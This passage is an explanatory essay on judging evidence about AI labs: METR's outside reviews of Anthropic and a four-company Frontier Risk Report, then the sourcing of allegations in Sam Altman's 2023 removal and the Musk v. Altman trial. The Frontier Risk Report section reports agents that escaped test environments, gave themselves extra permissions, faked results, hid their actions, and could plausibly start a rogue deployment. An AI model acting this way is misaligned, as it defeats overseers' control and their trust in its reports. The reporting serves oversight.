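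Preparing for outside review had already helped Anthropic correct its own account. Its July search for break-ins by its own models covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff collecting transcripts for METR in August found a set the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It counts in Anthropic's favour that it disclosed the missed set itself, but its first search was too narrow.

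### The Frontier Risk Report

A reviewer that examines several companies at once can show whether a problem is unique to one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

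METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

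The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some escaped from test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, and others faked results or tried to hide what they had done. The report came out two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI and its rivals could not reasonably treat such behaviour as unheard of when the attack happened.

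However, the 44 incidents don't show how often such incidents happen, because a company that watches its agents closely and shares what it finds will contribute more of them than one that doesn't. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is poor evidence about which is safest or most candid.

The companies couldn't block the report, but they could redact or anonymise their own information. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, they removed nothing important to its conclusions, though they did remove some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR also let each company leave silently before approving any of its information for publication. All four deserve some credit for staying, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

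### How to read a review of confidential evidence

It helps to know first who chose a review's scope and evidence. In the October review, METR read only one document, which Anthropic had written. METR could judge how well Anthropic had argued its case, find gaps in the argument, and spot differences between the two versions, but it could hardly discover a fact that Anthropic had left out of both.

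The next thing to check is who paid for the assessment, and in what form. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes the same arrangement METR had with OpenAI over Hugging Face, in which METR received no fee but could use the companies' models for free. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard better than the operational part, because it can't do this kind of review without the company's cooperation.

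The next questions are who can redact material and whether the reviewer may tell readers that something important is missing. METR's terms changed a good deal during 2026.

| METR publication | What METR saw | What the companies could do to the text | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Redact or anonymise their own information, but not block the report | That a redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions, if METR judged it so |
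| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part, or veto publication | That Anthropic had made none |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

Of these reviews, Anthropic could have vetoed only the October one, which was also the only one without redactions. The November assessment had better terms but lost most of its best evidence to redaction. A statement that a company redacted nothing is therefore reassuring only if the reviewer saw a lot of evidence in the first place. A veto is worse than heavy redaction in one respect, because the public may never learn that the review existed.

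In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that readers of such reviews may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should see enough evidence to form their own view on difficult scientific questions. Publishing that evidence also lets other experts spot an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly to the company. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that redactions and limited staff make full openness impossible. The November assessment falls well short of this demanding standard, although METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

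It also matters whether the reviewer depends on being invited back. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at will. METR admitted in May that its need for good relationships had affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it resisted. It had also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

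The October review, published a month after Gyges's article, shows that METR will publish severe criticism of Anthropic even under a veto. It doesn't show how much more severe an entirely independent reviewer would have been. As with the Hugging Face investigation, METR's praise deserves rather less weight than its criticism. METR's agreement that the risk was low is more credible than praise alone would be, because METR also tests the capabilities of Anthropic's models itself. METR had only Anthropic's account of the monitoring, yet it formed a lower opinion of the monitoring than it would have from the public version.

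## Weighing what board members and executives say

Outside reviewers mostly see what a company has written down. Directors and executives can also report what its leaders told them in private, including things nobody wrote down. Their accounts need careful handling because many of these witnesses hold shares in the company, work for its rivals or have quarrelled with the people they describe, and they often learned the key facts from one another. The fullest set of accounts concerns OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

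### The board's reason

On 17 November the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four directors had voted to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder; Helen Toner, an AI policy expert; Tasha McCauley; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

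The directors were reluctant to explain their decision even to OpenAI's executives, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. At one meeting the executives said the whole team would quit unless the directors explained the decision or resigned within 30 minutes. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back, and he returned within days.

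The announcement concerned what Altman told the board. The directors did not accuse him of misleading the public or releasing a dangerous model, and their statement isn't evidence that he did either. Most of the detail came out later, much of it in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause" in video testimony that the jury saw in May 2026. She said the pattern related to his honesty and candour and to his resistance to the board's oversight.

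A pattern of deception is harder to check than a single false statement. In a May 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman could always find an innocuous-sounding explanation for each incident, and that after years of this the four directors could no longer believe what he told them (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If she is right, anyone who examines the incidents one at a time will find each one minor and underestimate the problem. But people who have stopped trusting a colleague also tend to see deceit in ordinary misunderstandings, and enough of these can look like a pattern. The most useful incidents are therefore those in which Altman made a specific statement that someone can check against a record.

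Altman denies the pattern. He told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also doubted that a lack of candour "was the full reason" for his removal, and pointed out that the board had asked him to come back the next morning (Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026). The invitation is weak evidence about the board's reasons, because directors can try to reverse a decision that might destroy the company without changing their minds about why they made it.

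### Four allegations

To show that Altman deceived the board, a witness has to establish what he told the directors or kept from them, what the facts were, and that he knew them. Directors usually know firsthand only what Altman told them. They learn the facts from other people and have to infer what he knew.

Toner said in the 2024 interview that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The other three allegations appear in Hagey's account, which draws on insiders. Two of them involve a safety committee that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its main investor. The table shows what is publicly known about each allegation.

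| Allegation | Source | Firsthand? | Supporting document | Altman's answer | Safety or management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board did not hear about ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022 | Toner in an interview; Zilis at the trial | Yes, both served on the board | None known | General denial that he tried to deceive the board | Mostly management, though it concerns a release decision |
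| The board did not know that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund | Insiders, through Hagey | Directors know what they had heard; others could check the ownership | Legal records should show who owned the fund | He did not benefit from it | Management |
| Altman told the board that the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved one | Insiders, through Hagey | Directors heard the statement; Toner learned the true number later | None public; the committee's records should settle it | General denial only | Safety review |
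| Altman kept from the board a Microsoft trial of GPT-4 in India that the committee had not approved | Insiders, through Hagey; trial testimony about the test | Directors know what they had heard, but not what happened in India | None public | General denial only | Safety review |

The ChatGPT allegation has the best witnesses. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she has an obvious tie to one side. Toner has no such tie, and she told the same story two years before the trial. So it is fairly safe to accept that Altman launched ChatGPT without telling at least some of the directors.

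His reason is less clear. He may have thought the chatbot too minor to mention to the board, since few people expected it to become so popular. In that case, he misjudged its importance rather than concealing it. That would still be a serious mistake, because the board has a stronger claim than almost anyone to know about a release.

The startup fund is easier to investigate because ownership leaves legal records. Altman's answer that he didn't benefit from the fund doesn't address whether he told the board that he owned it. He could have gained nothing and still withheld a fact the directors needed to judge his conflicts of interest.

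At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, raised a similar point about Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. Altman had told senators that he had no equity in OpenAI, but had not mentioned an indirect interest through another company (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When Molo asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman had invested in, Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside where appropriate, but that answer doesn't cover the fund either.

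The allegation about the three enhancements would be the most serious if true, because it involves a definite false statement to the board about a safety review. It also has the weakest public evidence. Hagey's sources are insiders, and it isn't clear from the summary how Toner learned the true number. Even if the number is right, Altman might have repeated what staff had told him, or thought that approval of one enhancement covered all three. OpenAI hasn't published the committee's minutes, which would show what it had approved by the date of the board meeting, or Altman's messages, which would show what he had heard about it.

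Microsoft ran the India test, so Altman withheld information about it from the board only if he knew about it. There is more evidence for the test than for what Altman knew. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the test at the trial but thought the model itself posed no huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The article nonetheless lists the test among the warning signs that led the board to remove Altman.

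The two views are compatible. The board could have accepted that GPT-4 posed little danger and still have wanted to know that OpenAI's largest partner could test a model without going through the safety review, since the same gap would matter a great deal if a later model were more dangerous, as it might be. The review wasn't very rigorous in any case. Lopatto's notes on the trial (2026) quote Toner describing the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

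McCauley, another director, made the same general accusation as Toner in her testimony. The Mendocino Voice lists the two of them, Murati and Sutskever as the four witnesses who testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. When Molo asked him about the four, Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree with it. That answer is so broad that it is hard to weigh against any particular allegation. He could have said, for example, that he believed the committee had approved all three enhancements and named the person who told him so.

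### Tracing a claim to its source

One allegation about a safety review can be traced from a named witness to the board. In a video deposition played to the jury on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had said a new model didn't need to go to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). The DSB reviewed models before release and is probably the joint committee in Hagey's account, since descriptions of the India test use both names. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to the New Yorker article that *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites.

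Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing". She called this a "misalignment", but when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

The same claim appears in a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the board in 2023. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his questioning on 1 October 2025, he had discussed his concerns with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and one or more of them had asked him to collect supporting screenshots. On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to those three directors, using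 a form of disappearing email, because he feared a leak and believed Altman would make the discussions "disappear" if he learned of them.

In the title of one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the DSB. When Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him about the section, he confirmed that every screenshot in it had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. At the time he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but only "through secondhand knowledge", and he realised in hindsight that he hadn't known.

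The claim therefore travelled like this:

**Altman and Kwon → Murati → Sutskever's memo → Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo**

Murati is the only person in the chain who heard from both men and has publicly described what they told her. Sutskever could say that he had received her screenshots and believed her, but he had no firsthand knowledge of the conversations. A director who heard the claim from Murati and then read it in the memo still had only one witness. Hagey reports that Murati had expressed doubts about Altman directly to members of the board.

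Eddy asked whether Sutskever had since learned facts that changed his view. Sutskever said he hadn't, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He didn't withdraw the accusation. He said secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but as an invitation to investigate further.

Kwon is the obvious person to ask. He is now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and he doesn't appear to have said publicly what he told Altman. He might say that he never exempted the model, that he said something ambiguous that Altman took for an exemption, or that he changed his mind between the two conversations. His position at OpenAI would give him a reason to choose the gentler versions, so messages from the time would be more useful than what he remembers now. For example, if one of Murati's screenshots shows Kwon's own reply, a reader can rely on his words rather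 than her memory of them.

There is good evidence that Altman and Kwon gave Murati different accounts of whether the model needed a review. She was party to both conversations, collected screenshots at the time, and testified to the discrepancy under oath. It is less certain that Altman knew his account was false. Murati thought it was untrue, but he could have been mistaken, and she could not observe what Kwon had previously told him. The claim is not evidence that GPT-4 Turbo reached the public without a review, though a reader who knows only that Altman allegedly lied about the safety board might easily assume it did.

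Other parts of the memo have the same weakness. Sutskever wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's claim about why Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had left an earlier employer, without asking Brockman. When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him and he had fully believed Murati.

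Part of the memo was firsthand. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever knew directly what Altman had told him, but he relied on Jakub for what Altman had told Jakub. The conflict was about management and has no obvious connection to model safety, but it is better evidence of Altman's habits than anything Sutskever copied from Murati.

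Sutskever had also suggested in the memo that the board might speak to several other people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether anyone had done so, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about following up. He later said that secondhand knowledge calls for further investigation, which these interviews would have provided. A few interviews before the directors voted could have confirmed a good lead about the DSB or shown that there had been a misunderstanding.

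### Why Murati and Sutskever supported Altman's return

Murati and Sutskever supplied much of the case against Altman and then signed the letter asking for him back. Neither has described signing as a retraction. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart." She wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

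Sutskever misjudged how the staff would react. He told the lawyers he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He also recalled the executives warning at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

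Anyone who thought the company was about to collapse had good reason to sign the letter, whether they still believed the accusations or had come to doubt them. The signatures are therefore weak evidence about whether Altman had misled anyone. They do suggest that Murati and Sutskever didn't think his conduct was dangerous enough to justify removing him if that meant losing OpenAI.

Murati's later testimony fits this reading. She said that Altman had at times deceived her and others. When a lawyer asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always" after a long pause. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies* also cites testimony that he continued this behaviour after his return, including by delaying important decisions and giving different colleagues inconsistent messages. If so, her support for him in November did not mean she thought the problem had gone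 away.

Murati also testified that her criticism was "completely management related". She said she had a very hard job and wanted Altman to lead with clarity and not undermine her. This makes it difficult to cite her testimony as evidence that Altman was reckless about dangerous models, and anyone who quotes her on the DSB should quote this as well. But management and safety overlap in the DSB episode. A technology chief who gets two different answers about whether a model needs a safety review has a management problem, and if nobody checks, the model may be released without the review.

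Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, took a harsher view of Murati's role and wrote that her documents "mostly confuse her own story". Murati did help build a case for an outcome that she then opposed. She may have wanted the board to restrain Altman and not expected it to dismiss him. Her shifting position is a reason to be cautious about her motives, but it matters less for the screenshots, which she took before she had to choose a side in public.

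### What the witnesses stood to gain

Almost everyone who has described these events had something at stake. A witness's interest should cast the most doubt on testimony that serves it, and the least on testimony that goes against it or was given before the interest arose.

Sutskever's interests could have biased him for or against OpenAI. When he testified, he still held a financial stake in the company, which had grown in value since he left in 2024. His lawyer wouldn't let him say how much it was worth. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, because he didn't know who else it would be. The stake and the fees gave him reason to protect the company, so it means more that he confirmed under oath what he had written about Altman. But he had also founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, which might gain from damage to OpenAI.

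His admission that he relied on secondhand knowledge helped the company that was probably paying his lawyers. It is still credible because it didn't flatter him and because it rests on simple facts that Kwon could contradict, such as that the two had never spoken.

Sutskever had also formed his view of Altman before he saw the evidence in the memo. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. This doesn't show that he invented anything, but it does mean he was already inclined to believe the worst when Murati's screenshots reached him, which may be why it didn't occur to him to check them.

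Murati gained from Altman's removal by becoming interim chief executive for a few days. She now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, which could bias her 2026 testimony but can't have influenced screenshots from 2023. But she had a personal motive even then, given her complaint that Altman undermined her.

Toner's conflict with Altman was more open. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that treated Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Toner says that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board, and that the directors were by then "already talking pretty seriously" about whether to fire him. Sutskever thought publishing the paper was a strange thing for a director to do, "not far from obviously inappropriate", and at one point he supported removing her. The quarrel gave Toner a reason to want Altman gone before he could get rid of her.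 It also gave her firsthand experience of the behaviour she described, if the other directors accurately told her what he had said.

Eddy suggested another motive by asking Sutskever about Toner's connections to Anthropic. Toner and Holden Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who runs Anthropic with her brother Dario. Sutskever then testified that the directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive of them and that he was very unhappy about it. The talks went on "extremely briefly" before practical obstacles ended them.

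The merger would be a strong reason to doubt the directors' account if they had planned it before they removed Altman, but nothing in Sutskever's testimony shows that they did. He dated the proposal to the weekend after the removal, and he didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He had heard speculation about earlier contact with Anthropic, but nothing definite. By that weekend the board had removed its chief executive and faced a staff revolt, and it might have considered a merger because it needed someone to run the company. Emails between Toner and Anthropic from October and early November would be much better evidence of earlier planning than marriages between the people involved.

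Altman had more to lose than any of his critics. Musk wanted the court to remove him from OpenAI's leadership, and the company, which investors valued at $852 billion, was preparing a public share sale. Altman's testimony that the whole affair was miscommunication helped protect both his position and the sale. He also admitted under cross-examination that he had occasionally lied, but most honest people would have to admit the same, and it has no bearing on any of the four allegations.

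Musk was the plaintiff, and his company xAI competes with OpenAI. His lawyers chose many of the questions that produced this testimony. Campbell conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. These facts don't make the directors' accounts less reliable, because Toner had made her main accusations publicly two years before the trial.

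### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's removal. The firm had access to staff and documents, so it could have checked each allegation with the people involved, which the old directors had not done. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete, that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board.

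OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's report, a few paragraphs long, but not the report itself (OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024). According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust. The directors had acted within their broad discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. His conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale also found that the board had not acted because of worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances or what it told investors, customers and partners.

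This evidence about the old board is mixed. Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. But WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired, also concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November had accurately recounted its decision and reasons. The statement gave Altman's lack of candour as the reason, so the firm accepted an explanation that Altman questioned at the trial two years later. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith.

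The finding about product safety and the allegations about the safety committee can both be true. If Altman told the board that the committee had approved three enhancements when it had approved one, the directors could have lost trust in him without thinking that the other two were dangerous. His removal is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's products were unsafe in 2023, but better evidence that the directors thought they couldn't rely on what he told them, including about safety.

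The published summary gives the directors' reasons for acting but leaves out whether, as alleged, Altman misinformed them about the enhancements, withheld the India test or misreported Kwon's advice. The phrase "did not mandate removal" is compatible with almost any answer, because a board may keep a chief executive who has misled it if it thinks the alternative is worse. WilmerHale may have resolved each point using documents the public hasn't seen, or it may have focused on the directors' motives and procedure.

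OpenAI had good reasons not to publish the full report. Employees had probably spoken to the lawyers in confidence, and publication might have exposed legal advice. But those reasons don't explain why the summary has no finding, even in general terms, on whether Altman made false statements to the board. The board had made that accusation publicly, and outsiders had more reason to want it answered than any other.

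The terms of Altman's return also affect how far the review can be relied on. He testified that he had insisted on the old board leaving and on a stable new one that "would work with me". The new directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, joined the board as part of that settlement. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, though he was too far removed from the process to judge its integrity. WilmerHale may well have worked independently, but the board that decided how much to publish had reason to want the matter closed.

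### The New Yorker's documents

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who discussed it in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people, reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos, and obtained over 200 pages of documents related to a close colleague of Altman's (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, 2026).

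Documents from the time matter more than the number of interviews. By 2026 most of the people involved had read one another's accounts in the press and could easily have confused what they had read with what they remembered. A memo written at the time doesn't have that problem, although its writer may have chosen the incidents to support a conclusion they had already reached.

Sutskever's memo was among the documents, but its claim about the DSB has the same sourcing in the magazine as in the court records. The investigation adds more where it draws on other writers. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), Dario Amodei also compiled material about Altman while working at OpenAI, before leaving to found Anthropic. Amodei now has an obvious interest in OpenAI's troubles, but he didn't yet run a competitor when he worked there.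 He also left well before 2023, so his notes can't repeat what Murati told Sutskever that year.

Farrow and Marantz rightly describe the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", since the word "alleged" is needed. Amodei's notes can support the claim that colleagues distrusted Altman for years and that not all of their distrust began with Murati. They aren't evidence of what Kwon said about GPT-4 Turbo or how many enhancements the committee approved, because Amodei had already left.

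## Using court records

Journalists depend on people willing to talk or hand over documents, but a party to a lawsuit can often compel both. During discovery each side must give the other its relevant documents, and witnesses who lie at a deposition or in court risk prosecution for perjury. Sutskever's sworn account of how he put together his memo on Altman exists only because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. Court files also contain untested accusations, which news reports often quote in the same tone as sworn evidence, so readers need to know which kind of document a claim comes from.

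### Grading what a lawsuit produces

The table runs from the weakest material to the strongest.

| Material | What stands behind it | Example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation in a complaint | A lawyer needs some basis for it, but usually nobody has sworn to it | The Raine family's claim that OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o | It may be false, or may just repeat a press report |
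| Document from discovery | Someone wrote it at the time, usually without expecting to see it published | Early messages between Musk and Altman | The writer may have been mistaken or posturing, and other messages may change the meaning |
| Sworn testimony | The witness risks a perjury charge | Altman's account, to his own side's lawyers, of Musk's demands for control in 2017 | Memory fails, and the witness may be repeating what others said |
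| Testimony after cross-examination | An opposing lawyer has looked for errors and omissions | Rosie Campbell's criticism of OpenAI's safety process | The lawyer may not have asked the right question |
| Finding by a court | A judge or jury has heard both sides and decided | The finding that Musk sued too late | It covers only the question the court had to answer, and an appeal court may overturn it |

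This ranking is only rough. A message from 2023 may be better evidence of what someone said that year than the same person's sworn memory of it in 2026. Testimony generally ranks above documents because a witness can explain a document and answer questions about it. For instance, if Murati's screenshots include messages from Kwon, she could explain what he was replying to.

A deposition can fall into either testimony grade, depending on who asked the questions. For example, Sutskever was answering a lawyer for OpenAI, the company his memo had damaged, when he admitted that he had never spoken to Kwon.

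### Personal knowledge and hearsay

American federal courts let ordinary witnesses testify only about what they saw, heard or did. Sutskever could describe receiving Murati's screenshots, but he had no personal knowledge of what Kwon thought about the review.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Suppose a director testified, "Murati told me that Altman lied about the review." Murati's statement would be hearsay if Musk's lawyers offered it to prove that Altman lied. They could still offer it to explain why the director voted to remove Altman, because then it would matter only that the director heard it. Lawyers often argue over this distinction. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026),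 which set the rules for Musk's trial, requires lawyers to keep such arguments brief and gives "hearsay" and "not offered for the truth" as examples.

The hearsay rule has many exceptions. For example, a party's own words don't count as hearsay when the other side offers them as evidence, so Musk's lawyers could ask Murati what Altman had told her.

The rules of evidence control what a jury may hear, but much of a court file never has to meet them. A complaint can rest entirely on hearsay. At a deposition, the witness usually answers even when a lawyer objects, so a published transcript may include long passages that no jury would be allowed to hear.

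### The parties in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a charitable trust by moving the nonprofit's technology and staff into a for-profit company and enriching themselves. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. Shortly before the trial, OpenAI (2026) told the court that four of Musk's 26 original claims would go to trial against OpenAI and its executives. Two of those were left by the time the jury deliberated.

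WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that Musk had launched xAI about a year and a half before he sued. He wanted up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to himself. But he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company, which would have crippled a competitor. OpenAI (2025) centred its own claims against him on the allegation that he was trying to harm a competitor, describing press attacks, harassing lawsuits and a "sham bid" for its assets. Those allegations deserve the same caution as Musk's.

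The defendants had at least as much at stake. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Musk's lawyers said Brockman's share of OpenAI was worth $30 billion. They said Altman had stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which have since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI.

Musk's motives may have affected which messages his lawyers looked for and showed to the jury, though they can't change the contents of a message from 2023.

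### What discovery added

Journalists had reported many of the accusations against Altman before the trial, often from unnamed insiders. In the lawsuit, named witnesses, notably Murati and Sutskever, made some of these accusations under oath. Their testimony helped both sides, since it confirmed that senior people distrusted Altman but also showed that some of their accounts depended on one another.

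The exhibits also included private records from OpenAI's early years. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists emails, photographs and corporate documents, some of them from 2015. In one message quoted by Law360, Musk responded to Altman's request for money by insisting on discussing governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ordered the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m., so outsiders could check press coverage against the documents almost immediately.

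None of these documents settled the case. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document, text message, or legal contract" had emerged.

### How the record is shaped

The trial record is a poor source on OpenAI's safety work because the judge excluded most of the subject. Law360 reports that she repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length, and wouldn't let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said the case concerned a charitable trust and that a trial about AI damaging humanity might come another day. The lack of evidence about GPT-4's test results, for example, therefore doesn't count for or against OpenAI.

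Even on permitted subjects, the lawyers chose the witnesses and the questions, so an honest witness may leave out something important because nobody asked about it. Time was also limited. Musk and OpenAI each had 24 hours to present their case, including opening and closing arguments, and Microsoft had eight. Lawyers had also highlighted passages in exhibits before Sutskever saw them at his deposition, which would have drawn his attention to those passages.

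The jury saw only segments of McCauley's video deposition, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Lawyers pick such segments to help their case, and a witness may later qualify an answer that sounds definite in a clip. The full transcript, when available, is much better evidence.

Some evidence in a lawsuit never becomes public. Privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, which could make it hard to learn exactly what Kwon advised. A protective order limits who may see confidential material from discovery, and a court can seal documents, as the judge expected to do with some of Microsoft's. Sutskever's lawyer stopped him from stating the value of his OpenAI stake, so readers learned that he had one but could not tell how strongly it might have influenced him.

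Expert testimony needs particular care because experts can testify without personal knowledge of the events. Musk's lawyers hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about how nonprofits should operate. He charged $1,500 an hour, his normal consulting rate, and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. The fee doesn't make his opinions wrong, but Musk's lawyers probably wouldn't have called him if his opinions hadn't helped their case.

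Schizer's testimony is also easy to misquote. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on governance and had no evidence of his own about the release. Quoting his answer without the assumption makes it look as though an expert had confirmed the accusation.

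Press reports add their own errors. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* says McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo before "its launch in India". This appears to merge Murati's story about GPT-4 Turbo with Microsoft's earlier test of GPT-4 in India. Either McCauley or the reporter may have confused the two, and a reader would need the recording or transcript to find out. News outlets also disagree about which company Randall Jackson, who cross-examined Schizer, represented. Piedmont Exedra describes him as a lawyer for Microsoft, while Law360 lists him among OpenAI's lawyers.

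### Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, later on a team that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. Musk's lawyers called her to show that OpenAI had drifted from its mission. She testified from firsthand knowledge that the company had become more focused on products and had dissolved both her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. About half her team left OpenAI rather than take other jobs there, according to Business Insider.

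Campbell also criticised Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. She saw little danger in the model, but TechCrunch quotes her as wanting OpenAI to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

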